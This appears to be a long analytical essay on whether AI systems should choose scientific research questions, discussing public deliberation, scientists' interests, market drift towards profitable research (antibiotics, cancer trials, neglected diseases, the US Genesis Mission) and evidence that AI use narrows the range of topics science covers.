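Even if people reliably paid a large premium for control, that would not prove that control is valuable. People pay for things that do them no good. Some drive long distances because they are afraid of flying, although flying is safer. This shows that they want to drive, and a considerate government would give that some weight, but wanting to drive doesn't make it a better choice. Likewise, if everyone were happy to let a machine decide, they might still be giving up something worth having.

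The experiments are also a poor model of democracy. A participant who bets on her own answer has complete control over a decision that mostly affects herself. In a vote on the research budget, she would have a tiny share of control over a decision that affects millions of other people, and her wish to be in charge is no reason for them to let her. Any value in the vote itself would come from people deciding together. It is much less obvious that people miss this when it's gone, or that it is worth as much as the parents' right to name their child.

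### Four objections

**Most people have no say now.** Heidari and Mohseni admit that scientists and funders choose most research questions with little input from the people affected. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, mentions the injustices that have shaped who gets to do science and the questions that went unstudied because nobody paid attention to the people who had them. If the agency has never asked patients what they want, patients lose no say when a machine replaces its staff, and a machine that knew their wishes might serve them better.

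Heidari and Mohseni reply that this is a reason to make deliberation more inclusive, not to replace it. That is a fair statement of what would be best, but it is less satisfying if inclusive deliberation is not on offer and the real alternatives are a well-informed machine and a committee that ignores patients. The committee would still have one advantage, because people know how to put pressure on it. Patients can protest outside its office, get a newspaper interested or vote for a party that promises to replace its members. They have these means even without a formal say, and would want to know what would replace them before giving them up.

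**One voice changes little.** If a million other people vote between two plans and each is equally likely to choose either, the chance of an exact tie, which one more vote would break, is about

√(2 / (π × 1,000,000)) ≈ 0.0008,

or one in 1,250. If the others lean even slightly towards one plan, the chance is usually far smaller. A citizen could reasonably conclude that she has almost no influence to lose.

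She would be right about influence. A voice can do more than a vote, since one patient may describe a problem that no one else had noticed, but a perfect system would already have noticed it. Anyone who defends taking part therefore has to say that an equal share in the decision matters even when it changes nothing. Most people seem to think something like this about elections. They would be insulted to learn that officials had thrown away their ballots, even if the result was never close. But officials who threw away only some people's ballots would be treating those people as less than the rest. If a machine made voting unnecessary for everyone, that insult would disappear, leaving only the value of deciding together.

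Much research produces its benefits decades later, for people not yet born. They cannot take part in choosing the research, whether people or machines make the choice, so the value of taking part gives today's citizens no special right to decide for them. An AI system that could predict what future people would want might treat them better than voters do, since voters have an interest in getting the benefits early.

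People living in 2080 can't vote in 2026, but they will have their own decisions to make, and citizens today can leave them institutions that let them choose and enough knowledge to choose well. This is a reason to be careful with anything later generations could not undo, including a system so embedded in a country's research that nobody remembers how to manage without it. It is only a weak reason to reject such a system's advice this year.

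**An AI could include more people.** A citizens' panel on resistant infections might have 100 members. An AI system could interview two million people in their own languages, including people who couldn't take a week off work to sit on a panel. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that gathers people's preferences and drafts agendas from them, because research priorities might then follow more closely what patients, farmers and others with a stake in the results want.

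But knowing everyone's preferences is not enough to decide what to do. Suppose the system learns exactly how people rank three subjects for a new research programme.

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Hospitals | Newborns | Farms |
| 35% | Farms | Newborns | Hospitals |
| 25% | Newborns | Hospitals | Farms |

If the subject with the most first choices wins, the programme will be about hospitals. But 60% of people prefer newborns to hospitals, and 65% prefer newborns to farms, so newborns would beat either alternative in a head-to-head vote. Both rules treat every person equally but give different results from the same perfectly accurate data, so somebody has to choose which rule to use. The system could predict which rule people would pick if they talked it over, but people disagree about rules too, so it would need a further rule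 to combine those opinions.

The two million would also have spoken to the system and not to one another. A farmer who had told it that farms come first might have changed his mind after meeting the parents of a sick baby. The system might predict this change and count him on the parents' side, but he would be surprised to find himself there when he had never heard from them. An AI could help by bringing people together and passing on their arguments. This would support their deliberation, which Heidari and Mohseni have no reason to oppose.

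### What scientists would lose

The public's interest in choosing what science studies is different from scientists' interest in doing the research. Togelius defends the scientists' interest in *Please, don't automate science!*, a post from 8 December 2025. He describes a panel at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where the speakers discussed replacing people at every stage of the scientific process. Togelius told them that this was evil. He said that the room was full of mostly young researchers who loved their work, and that the panel was planning to take away a key source of meaning in their lives.

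One panellist asked Togelius whether he would really put the joy of doing science ahead of a cure for cancer. He answered that people would eventually cure cancer anyway, and that a faster cure would not be worth it if people could never do science again. Another panellist said that people still play chess although computers are far better at it, so they could do science as a hobby. Togelius found this unsatisfying because he does not consider playing games as meaningful as adding to human knowledge.

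Togelius does not object to all automation. He helps develop AI methods for science, and he distinguishes "weak" automation, in which people keep important roles, from "strong" automation, which makes them redundant. Shah argues in *In Defense of (Human-led) Science* that doing research is also valuable because years of training change people, teaching them judgment and intellectual virtues they could not get any other way.

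Many scientists feel the loss Togelius describes, and several people thanked him afterwards for voicing a worry they already had. But this loss is a weak reason to make patients wait. Most people with resistant infections are not researchers, and they could fairly ask why they should stay ill so that someone else can have a meaningful career.

Having fulfilling research work is also different from choosing the research questions. A public vote could set every research priority and leave all the work to machines, and Togelius's young researchers would have nothing to do. Or an AI system could choose every question and assign them to human scientists, who would have fulfilling work on an agenda that no one had voted for. Togelius combines the two claims when he adds that people should be in charge of their own progress. That second claim applies to patients and farmers as much as to scientists,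 and it has to be justified by the arguments about legitimacy and equality.

Even people who don't care whether scientists enjoy their jobs may have a reason to want some of them to stay in research. In *Making AI Political*, Togelius suggests that democracy works partly because people can bring society to a halt by refusing to work. Scientists have a small version of this power. If a government wanted research into making a bacterium more dangerous, it would have to find biologists willing to do it, and some would refuse or tell a journalist. If machines did all the research, the government could go ahead without them, unless the machines refused too.

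## How research drifts towards what the market rewards

Research priorities can change without anyone deciding that they should, and such a change is harder to see and oppose than a government's order to do dangerous research. A drug company drops a project because the product would not earn enough, an investor backs one start-up rather than another, and a student picks the field with more jobs. Each may have good reasons, but over 20 years such decisions can move a whole field away from questions that matter to millions of people.

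One of the main reasons research drifts towards what the market rewards is that people use market signals, such as prices, expected revenue and investor demand, to judge what is worth researching. This complicates the case for people continuing to choose research questions, because people have been the ones following these signals so far.

### Why firms leave useful questions alone

Economists distinguish between the private return on research, which is what the funder gains, and the social return, which is what everyone gains, including the funder. A firm has a financial reason to pay for research if the private return is higher than the cost, regardless of how much others gain.

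In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, Nelson (1959) explained why firms have little reason to pay for basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a product. Its results are often useful somewhere unexpected. If a company that makes cleaning products discovers how bacteria exchange genes, most of the benefit may go to hospitals and vaccine makers, and the company may have no use for the result. Nelson expected firms with many kinds of products to do more basic research because they are more likely to have a use for what they find.

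Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that knowledge is hard to sell because buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Knowledge is also cheap to pass on, so competitors can often use a discovery without sharing the cost of making it. A patent lets the inventor charge for some discoveries, but the higher price stops some people from benefiting. Arrow concluded that a market would spend too little on research, especially basic research.

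Another problem with antibiotics is that bacteria become resistant faster the more people take a drug, so doctors keep a new antibiotic in reserve for patients whom the older ones have failed. This is good medical practice, but it limits sales. In June 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration approved plazomicin, which Achaogen had developed for resistant urinary infections. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy ten months later. One bankruptcy proves little, but limited sales give the drug company in the resistant infections case a reason to drop the subject.

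### Treatments that take too long to test

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) looked for this kind of distortion in cancer research. A company usually applies for a patent before it tests a drug on patients. The patent normally lasts 20 years from the application, so each extra year of testing leaves one year less to sell the drug without competition. If a company applies just before a trial starts, a three-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales, while a 15-year trial leaves five. Impatient managers or investors make the long trial even less attractive.

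Cancer is a useful case because many trials have to continue until enough patients have died to show whether the treatment extends life. This happens sooner when the patients have advanced cancer. Budish and colleagues give the example of two prostate cancer trials. The trial in patients whose cancer had spread followed them for a median of 12.8 months, while the trial in patients whose cancer had not spread followed them for 9.1 years.

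One study combined records of cancer trials since 1973 with US data on how long patients survive each type and stage of cancer. Where patients survived longer, there were fewer trials. This could be because people who will die soon need new treatments more urgently, but two other results suggest that the longer wait for trial results also matters. The pattern was stronger for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones. Blood cancers, for which regulators had long accepted early signs such as blood counts in place of survival, attracted more research than other cancers with similar survival.

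Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. This figure is much less certain than the pattern behind it, because it depends on how much extra research on other cancers would have helped patients, and nobody did that research.

### Diseases of people who cannot pay

The gap between private and social returns is also large for diseases that mainly affect poor people. *The Drug and Vaccine Landscape for Neglected Diseases* (Pedrique et al., 2013) counted 850 new medical products that reached the market between 2000 and 2011. Only 37, about 4%, were for neglected diseases such as malaria, tuberculosis and sleeping sickness, although neglected diseases caused about 11% of the world's disease burden. Of the 336 products that contained a new compound, only four were for these diseases.

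Comparing research with disease burden can mislead, because some diseases already have cheap, effective drugs that patients can't get, and another drug would not help them much. But sales prospects clearly matter too, as the sources of funding suggest. G-FINDER, an annual survey by Policy Cures Research, put worldwide spending on neglected disease research at roughly $4 billion a year in the early 2020s. Governments supplied around two-thirds and industry less than a fifth. Over the same period, members of the main US drug industry association spent around $100 billion a year on all research.

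### What happens when research gets cheaper

AI could reduce the problem by making research cheaper. Suppose a firm is considering two questions. Question X is about a simple treatment for infected newborns in poor countries, and question Y is about a more convenient version of a drug that already sells well. Each costs 8 units to answer today, and AI would cut the cost of each to 0.8.

| | Question X | Question Y |
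|---|---|---|
| Value to society | 100 | 20 |
| Value to the firm | 5 | 10 |
| Firm's gain at a cost of 8 | −3 | 2 |
| Society's gain at a cost of 8 | 92 | 12 |
| Firm's gain at a cost of 0.8 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| Society's gain at a cost of 0.8 | 99.2 | 19.2 |

At a cost of 8, the firm pursues only Y, although X would bring society more than seven times as much after costs. At a cost of 0.8, both questions are profitable. The firm still earns more from Y, but it now has a reason to pursue X as well, even without a subsidy or any greater concern for newborns.

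This works only if there is enough computing capacity for both. Suppose firms have 60 questions like X and 60 like Y, but computers can handle only 60 projects a year. Firms will choose the 60 like Y, which are worth 1,200 to society in total. If capacity grows to 90 projects, firms will add 30 questions like X, which are worth another 3,000, more than the first 60 projects combined.

A shortage also raises the price. Running a project may cost only 0.8, but the owner of the computers can charge whatever funders will pay, and someone with a question like Y would pay up to 10. Once the price goes above 5, nobody will pay to pursue X for its private return, and most of the saving from AI goes to the owner of the computers.

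Some costs may also stay high however much computing there is. If 6 of the original 8 pays for a trial in newborns and AI makes the rest free, X still loses money and Y still earns 4. The cancer trials suggest that such costs could be common, since faster analysis doesn't make patients' outcomes appear sooner.

AI can weaken the drift towards profitable research questions or leave it much as it is. A system that answers questions better would help with less profitable ones only if firms had capacity left after taking up the more profitable ones, and firms might keep finding more of those.

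### How AI could strengthen the drift

AI could also strengthen the drift, most directly through ownership. Whoever controls a powerful system can decide which questions it works on first and who else may use it. Heidari and Mohseni note that AI companies now help shape science, but that the scientific community's norms do not bind them in the same way, even when their own researchers take part in that community. They therefore admit that following their recommendations would not be enough to keep research under human direction.

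Heidari and Mohseni mention that in October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal model had produced the results, many with proofs that a computer can check. Heidari and Mohseni do not say who chose the problems. OpenAI's staff, the model itself, and mathematicians who had already published lists of open problems may each have played a part.

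*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Erdős had posed the question, but someone at OpenAI, or the model, still had to pick it from all the problems that mathematicians have left open. Researchers without access to the model could not use it on a different problem.

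Proofs like these earn little money directly, but solving a famous problem is good publicity. A company that needs to impress investors may therefore choose a famous problem over an obscure one whose solution would be more useful.

The order in which fields get AI tools could also matter. Suppose fields A and B each produce 10 results for every $10 million. Developers build tools for A first, because drug companies will pay for them, and A then produces 30 results for the same money. A funder who compares results per dollar will move money from B to A, even if each result in B does five times as much good. Developers then have even more reason to build tools for A.

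Jeannot expects unequal access to the best AI systems to split science in two. Researchers without access would keep publishing, and developers would use their papers to train systems that those researchers could not use. These researchers would make the leading institutions more productive while falling further behind themselves.

The choice of questions also depends on how quickly a computer can check the answers. A computer can quickly check a formal proof or test whether a program runs faster, but it can't quickly show whether cleaner farms lead to fewer infections in hospitals. Developers can improve their systems most easily on questions with fast, clear answers, and researchers who need results have a reason to choose those questions. Budish and colleagues' findings on blood cancers suggest that a quick measure of success can attract research even without AI.

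AI could also help here. If it could reliably predict long-term survival from early signs, regulators could accept shorter trials, and treatments for early-stage cancer would become a better investment.

Investors' expectations may favour quick answers too. Jeannot points out that computing hardware becomes obsolete in three to five years, which presses its owners to use it intensively while they can. If hardware costs $1 billion and lasts four years, it loses an average of $250 million in value a year, and income from research that might pay off in 15 years will come too late to cover that loss. By contrast, a researcher who trained in her twenties may still be producing knowledge 30 years later.

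Enthusiasm for AI can also affect which tools get funding. In the preprint by Binz and colleagues, Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West argued in 2023 that hype about language models draws money and talent away from more promising specialised tools, but they gave no figures. Schulz and colleagues replied in the same preprint that language models are popular because one tool can do many jobs. Even if that is why they are popular, a useful specialised tool could still go without funding.

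These routes are all plausible, but it is hard to say how strong they are. Jeannot relies mainly on argument and a comparison with the industrial revolution, and does not measure how much money or how many researchers have moved between fields. He does give one detailed example of who controls the agenda, and parts of it can be checked against official documents.

### Who set the agenda of the Genesis Mission

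The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up science with AI. Jeannot argues that it serves the agenda of the institutions that built it rather than that of science as a whole. He also claims that it leaves out climate science "not by accident".

The executive order that created the programme, which appears in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), supports his description of who made the choice:

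1. The Secretary of Energy had 60 days to list at least 20 "challenges" that the programme could help to address. They had to span priority areas including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information, and semiconductors.
2. The president's science and technology adviser then had 30 days to review the list and work with other agencies on an expanded version.
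3. Every year, the Secretary updates the list to reflect progress, new national needs and the administration's research priorities.

Participating agencies must use the programme's shared computing platform for research that fits the expanded list. The order gives neither the public nor researchers outside government a formal role in drawing up the list, although the work depends on money from Congress.

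The U.S. Department of Energy announced 26 challenges for its Genesis Mission in February 2026. According to *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), the department selected each one for its potential to bring Americans measurable benefits and to speed up progress through the programme's AI platforms, research facilities and partnerships with companies. A very important question that suited neither AI nor the department's facilities would have had little chance of selection.

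Of the 26 challenges in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, eleven concern nuclear energy, nuclear weapons or other nuclear work. Another is about data centres, and the challenges on microchips, nuclear power and the electricity grid all mention demand from AI or data centres. The programme therefore uses AI partly to help supply the chips, electricity and data centres that AI runs on.

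Jeannot is right that none of the 26 challenges is named after climate science, but he overstates his case if he means that the programme leaves out atmospheric science. One challenge, "Predicting U.S. Water for Energy", covers cloud physics and the water cycle, and the department's case for it relies partly on its Earth system model. The challenge aims to predict water supplies over weeks to years, largely to support energy production. A climate scientist might use the same model to study warming over several decades, so the programme leaves out climate questions more than the tools for studying them.

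The list also includes "Unleashing Subsurface Strategic Energy Assets", which aims to make oil, gas and geothermal heat cheaper to extract. This fits Jeannot's view that the administration's politics shaped the list. The order also supports his view, because it ties the yearly updates to the administration's priorities, but neither document gives a reason for leaving out a climate challenge.

Jeannot describes the infrastructure as costing tens of billions of dollars and involving 17 national laboratories. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) confirms the number of laboratories, but the cost is harder to confirm. Scientific American reported that the original order did not specify a budget and came during large cuts to federal research grants. In July 2026, the government announced commitments of more than $5 billion. The total could be much higher if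 it included the laboratories' existing computers and buildings, but that would not be new money for the programme.

The July expansion also changed the agenda. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), more than 15 agencies have promised to contribute, and the new challenges include childhood cancer and the causes of chronic disease. A NASA challenge to analyse decades of space data mentions Earth science. These additions, made after the June version of Jeannot's essay, weaken his account of a fixed agenda. But climate and drug-resistant infections still have no challenges of their own.

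Some of the programme's priorities offer little commercial reward. Hundreds of rare childhood cancers are an unattractive market for drug companies, and an attempt to unify physics "from quarks to the cosmos" has no obvious customers. The programme is also an odd example of drift, because identifiable officials chose its priorities deliberately. Drift could follow if work outside those priorities became slower and harder to fund, as Jeannot fears. He adds that a new government can change the priorities but inherits the computers and laboratories its predecessor built.

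People still set the main objectives. The U.S. Department of Energy describes URSA as a set of AI agents that can start from a high-level scientific objective, plan research steps, propose hypotheses and run computational experiments. Researchers also submitted proposals to the programme, and the department selected 278 projects. People therefore made the choices, but most scientists and citizens had no part in setting the agenda.

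### When institutions no longer need people

Jeannot is concerned with who controls research infrastructure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms and governments serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people healthy and reasonably content. Votes and consumer spending also give people influence, but that influence weakens if institutions can get what they need from machines.

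This could happen as firms and governments replace people one task at a time, because each replacement saves money or helps them keep up with competitors. No AI system would have to rebel or deceive anyone. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses of influence to reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to change laws, which would make it harder for voters to protect their interests.

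Automation could affect research by lowering people's incomes, even if scientists kept their jobs. Suppose a million people have a disease, and each can pay $1,000 for a treatment that would cost $800 million to develop. If there are no other costs, a firm can expect $1 billion in revenue, so it develops the treatment. If automation then lowers people's incomes and each can pay only $700, expected revenue falls to $700 million and the firm drops the project, although the disease is just as bad. Meanwhile, the owners of AI systems might pay generously for research on chips and cooling.

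This outcome is far from certain. People could own shares in AI companies or receive some of the profits through taxes, and their spending would still attract research. Institutions also sometimes help people they do not need. Foreign governments and charities pay for research on malaria and sleeping sickness, although few of the patients are their voters or donors. Some of this is self-interest, since soldiers and travellers catch malaria too, but it is hard to believe that all of it is.

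Neglected diseases are not a reassuring precedent, because people whom firms can't profit from may get some research, but much less than their illnesses justify. If AI made many more people economically unnecessary, charities and governments would have a much larger research gap to fill.

### What can be said for the market

Market signals are often useful. Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that knowledge about needs and circumstances is scattered among millions of people, and that prices let them act on it without anyone collecting it all. Strong demand for a more convenient drug may show that patients find the existing one hard to take. A committee of biologists might dismiss question Y as trivial because none of its members has had to take the existing drug four times a day.

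Prices reflect how much money people have as well as what they need. If one man will pay $1,000 to treat his baldness and another can pay only $10 to survive malaria, the first man's market signal is 100 times as strong. Market signals are even less informative about basic research, because no one can set a price on an answer whose uses are still unknown.

Governments and universities also have biases. The Genesis Mission shows how a government can favour its own political and military aims, and scientists who depend on publications have reasons to avoid risky questions. Moving the choice from firms to an agency or a university might not bring anyone closer to question X, because the agency may favour impressive machines and the university may favour famous journals. But the cancer trials suggest that public funding can correct one bias, since publicly funded trials were less skewed towards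 short projects.

Governments can also change what firms find profitable by offering prizes. In the example with a cost of 8, a prize of a little over 3 would make X worth pursuing. If computing capacity is scarce and each project costs 0.8, the prize has to be more than 5, because X must now earn the firm more than Y. A shortage of computing can therefore make redirecting research more expensive even when the research itself has become cheaper.

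Purchase commitments work in a similar way. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in subsidies to companies that supplied poor countries with suitable pneumococcal vaccines. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that three vaccines had qualified and had reached more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. However, companies were already testing suitable vaccines when the commitment began, so it is better evidence that such commitments can increase supply than that they can change which questions companies study.

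Health services can use the same idea for antibiotics. In 2022, the National Health Service in England began to pay a fixed yearly fee of up to £10 million for access to each of two antibiotics, however many patients received them. The companies no longer lost income when doctors held the drugs in reserve. Both drugs already existed, and England is a small part of the world market. The fees alone would therefore probably not persuade a company to start a new research programme, but similar payments from more countries might.

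These schemes need someone to decide in advance what deserves the money. That is possible for a vaccine against a known disease, but much harder for a discovery that nobody expects. Jeannot points out that nobody planned the discovery of penicillin. Grants that leave researchers free to follow a surprising result suit such discoveries better than a prize for a named product.

### Would human choice cure the drift?

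Human choice alone would not prevent this drift. In the example, a human manager chooses Y over X, and an AI system instructed to maximise the firm's profit would do the same. A more capable system might increase the drift by finding profitable questions that the manager had missed. The same system would choose X if the firm's owners told it to maximise the benefit to society, but owners who wanted a profit would have no reason to do so.

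The closing responses in the preprint by Binz and colleagues do not directly address the market's influence on which questions scientists study. Bender, Bergstrom and West warn that deadlines and pressure to publish will tempt scientists to misuse language models, but they do not discuss how incentives affect the choice of topics. Botvinick and Gershman want human scientists to keep the key decisions, but this would not help a scientist whose employer pays only for questions the market rewards.

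A public agency is better placed than the firm because it doesn't need to earn its money back. It could ask an AI system to search for questions with high social value but low private value, then fund the most promising. The agency would still have to judge what counts as valuable, since the 100 in the example is not a price anyone can look up. It would also need access to enough computing capacity, which is one argument for publicly governed models.

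Drift depends more on the chooser's aims and on who pays for the research than on whether the chooser is a person or an AI, so it is not a general reason to prefer human choosers. An AI system working for an agency that wanted to help newborns could do more to correct the drift than a manager working for a company that did not.

But people inside firms sometimes act against market signals. In the late 1970s, William Campbell, a scientist at the drug company Merck, suggested that ivermectin, which Merck was developing to treat parasites in animals, might lead to a treatment for river blindness. The disease mainly affects poor people in Africa, who could not have paid much for one. Merck tested the drug in people, found that it worked, and in 1987 promised to give it away for as long as patients needed it.

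The market deserves some of the credit, because much of the work on ivermectin was funded in the expectation of sales to farmers. But someone at Merck had to ask whether the drug could help people who would not buy it. An AI system instructed to maximise profit might have noticed the same possibility and ranked it near the bottom. The system could have ranked it near the top if someone at Merck had wanted to give it different instructions.

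## The range of questions when many researchers rely on the same systems

Even if every funder and firm told its AI system to look for the questions that would benefit society most, researchers could still end up studying too few questions, because advice that is good for one laboratory may be bad if every laboratory follows it.

In the resistant infections case, 20 laboratory heads might separately ask the same system for a promising question. If hospitals keep detailed records of infections and farms don't, the system may suggest studying hospital records to 15 of them. Each of the 15 could do the study with existing data and would be sensible to accept the suggestion. But the field would then have 15 overlapping studies of hospitals and very little on farms, even though nobody had decided that farms mattered less.

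The overlap in this example occurs because the system gives similar answers to people with similar interests and because AI tools work best where data are plentiful. The second cause would draw researchers to hospital records even if they all chose their own questions. Neither cause depends on profit, so a field could narrow this way without commercial funding.

### Papers that use AI cover less ground

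Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked for narrowing in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. The papers came from biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics because many researchers in those fields develop AI methods instead of using them to study something else.

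The researchers trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI. On a sample of papers labelled by experts, it had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 would mean that it found every AI paper and flagged no others. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

To measure the range of topics, they used another program to turn each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took 1,000 AI papers from a discipline, found their average position *c*, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

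knowledge extent = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖,

where *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*. They did the same for 1,000 papers that did not use AI, and repeated the whole comparison 1,000 times. Equal samples matter because a larger group of papers would tend to spread further anyway.

| What they compared | Result for AI |
|---|---|
| Papers a scientist publishes per year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations a scientist receives per year | 4.84 times as many |
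| Time before a junior scientist leads a project | 1.37 years shorter |
| Median knowledge extent | 4.63% smaller |
| How often papers that cite the same work also cite one another | 22% less |

AI papers had a smaller knowledge extent than other papers in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The abstract describes this as a 4.63% fall in the "collective volume of scientific topics studied", but the figure compares the two groups of papers, not science before and after AI. Since AI papers are less than 1% of the total, they could cluster on a few topics while science as a whole covered as many as before. Knowledge extent is also a distance that depends on the farthest paper in each sample, not a count of topics.

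The availability of data seems to explain much of the clustering. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was more common on topics with abundant data, but had almost no relation to a topic's earlier impact or funding priority. They also found signs of duplicated work. Among papers that cited the same earlier work, the closest pairs that did not cite each other were much closer in subject than the closest pairs that did. Some researchers may therefore have done nearly the same work without noticing, a pattern Hao and colleagues call "lonely crowds".

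They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. Researchers in data-rich fields may take up AI because it suits topics they would have studied anyway. The career figures have a similar problem, because scientists who publish more have more chances to publish at least one AI paper, although the advantage remained in a comparison of scientists with similar early careers. Most of the data come from the decades before ChatGPT, when scientists mainly used AI to analyse data. The study is therefore much better evidence about how plentiful data attracts researchers than about what happens when they ask AI to suggest research questions.

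### Evidence from newer tools

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) found a similar concentration. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics was 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI than among those that didn't. There was no such difference between papers that used other methods and papers that used none, so the concentration probably doesn't come just from using a specialised technique.

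AI can also draw researchers to neglected questions by supplying data they lacked. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied what happened after AlphaFold predicted the structures of proteins. Basic research on proteins whose structures were previously unknown rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. Hill and Stein have not yet found a similar shift in early drug development.

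*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the words and technical terms in papers from before and after 2022, when language models came into wide use. The range of topics hardly changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science, it had been shrinking since long before 2022. In the health and life sciences, it was already shrinking and shrank much faster after 2022, but the timing alone does not show that language models caused this. Papers can also look alike because they share a format, even when their topics differ.

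Grant proposals reflect the choice of question more directly, because researchers write them before doing the work. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied confidential proposals from two large US universities and all the public awards of the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They estimated from the wording how much each applicant had used a language model, then measured how much each project differed from those the same agency had funded the year before.

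When the same investigator used a language model more, the project tended to be closer to recently funded work. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points for NSF awards and four for NIH awards. Similar wording does not seem to explain this, since the average distinctiveness of abstracts from 2021 hardly changed when Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite them.

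This is probably the best evidence that AI help and more conventional projects go together, but it does not show which leads to the other. Investigators may be more willing to let a language model write a safe proposal than an unusual one. NIH proposals with high language model use were also about four percentage points more likely to be funded, while the NSF data showed no such advantage. So if language models do make proposals more conventional, NIH applicants may have little reason to resist this.

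Experiments can test more directly whether AI gives people similar ideas. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that AI help made individual short stories more creative but also more alike. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small Claude model the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers, one researcher at a time, and asked it for one research direction for each. Two pairs of researchers received near-duplicates, all about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. That is a modest amount of repetition, and it is hard to say whether the model increased it, because we don't know what the researchers would have chosen themselves.

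### Why a field needs more than the best approach

Some overlap is useful because several teams working on one question can check one another's results. Hao and colleagues also accept that a narrower focus may speed up practical solutions. But overlap is harmful when a field neglects an alternative that might have worked.

Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can do better if some of its members pursue an approach that looks less promising. Suppose ten teams are looking for a treatment for the same resistant infection. Approach A has a 0.6 chance of producing one, and approach B has an independent 0.3 chance. If each team asks a well-informed system which approach is more likely to succeed, the system will correctly answer A every time. If all ten teams follow this advice, the chance of a treatment is 0.6.

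If five teams work on each approach instead, and neither approach suffers from having fewer teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.72.

Each team that moves to B works on an approach that is half as likely to succeed, but its move makes patients more likely to get a treatment. This advantage shrinks if the approaches need more than five teams to do well.

| Effect of having five teams instead of ten | Chance for A | Chance for B | Chance that at least one succeeds |
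|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Small | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Moderate | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.49 |

With a moderate effect, an equal split is no better than putting everyone on A, and with a large effect it is clearly worse. But an uneven split could still be slightly better than putting all ten teams on A. If nine teams on A had a 0.59 chance and one team on B had a 0.10 chance, their combined chance would be 0.63.

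How much a field gains from variety therefore depends on how much an extra team adds to an approach others are already trying. Teams on the same approach may tend to fail together, for example because the bacterium has a defence that defeats approach A however skilfully they try it. In that case, the tenth team adds little and would be more useful on another approach. The approaches also have to be able to succeed in different cases. If B could work only in cases where A worked too, splitting the teams would never raise the chance of success above 0.6.

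Kitcher also pointed out that the desire for credit can help divide the work. If ten equally good teams share a 0.6 chance on A, each has a 0.06 chance of finding the treatment first. A single team on B has a 0.10 chance, so an ambitious team has a reason to move. But that team has to know that the other nine are working on A, and a system that advises each team privately might not reveal this.

A field can also give up on a good approach too soon. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who repeatedly choose whichever of two methods looks better and learn from the results of others in their network. If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky results can lead the whole group to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In the model, groups that shared less information took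 longer to agree but more often settled on the better method.

Zollman's example is stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria often do cause them.

An AI system that reads every new result and advises everyone at once could make this kind of mistake more likely. The alphaXiv agents behaved rather like Zollman's scientists when they followed an early leader once they could see one another's scores. However, Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that sharing less information helps only when the better method is hard to identify. Zollman also found that a group can stay divided for too long, so variety is useful only up to a point.

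### Could a better system vary its suggestions?

Heidari and Mohseni accept that more capable systems might avoid the narrowing by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Joshua Gans that also suggest the problem could be temporary. In these models, moderately capable AI makes familiar subjects easier to study, so scientists stay with them, but sufficiently capable AI leads them to take on more novel research.

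Xu and colleagues have already built a system that varies its suggestions. It writes several research directions for each researcher and scores how well each one fits that person. It then chooses one for each researcher, using

fit − *λ* × similarity to the closest direction already chosen for someone else.

Suppose one direction has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9, while another has a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.4. If *λ* is 0.1, the first scores 0.71 and the second 0.74, so the system picks the second. The researcher gets a slightly worse match, and the field avoids a near-duplicate.

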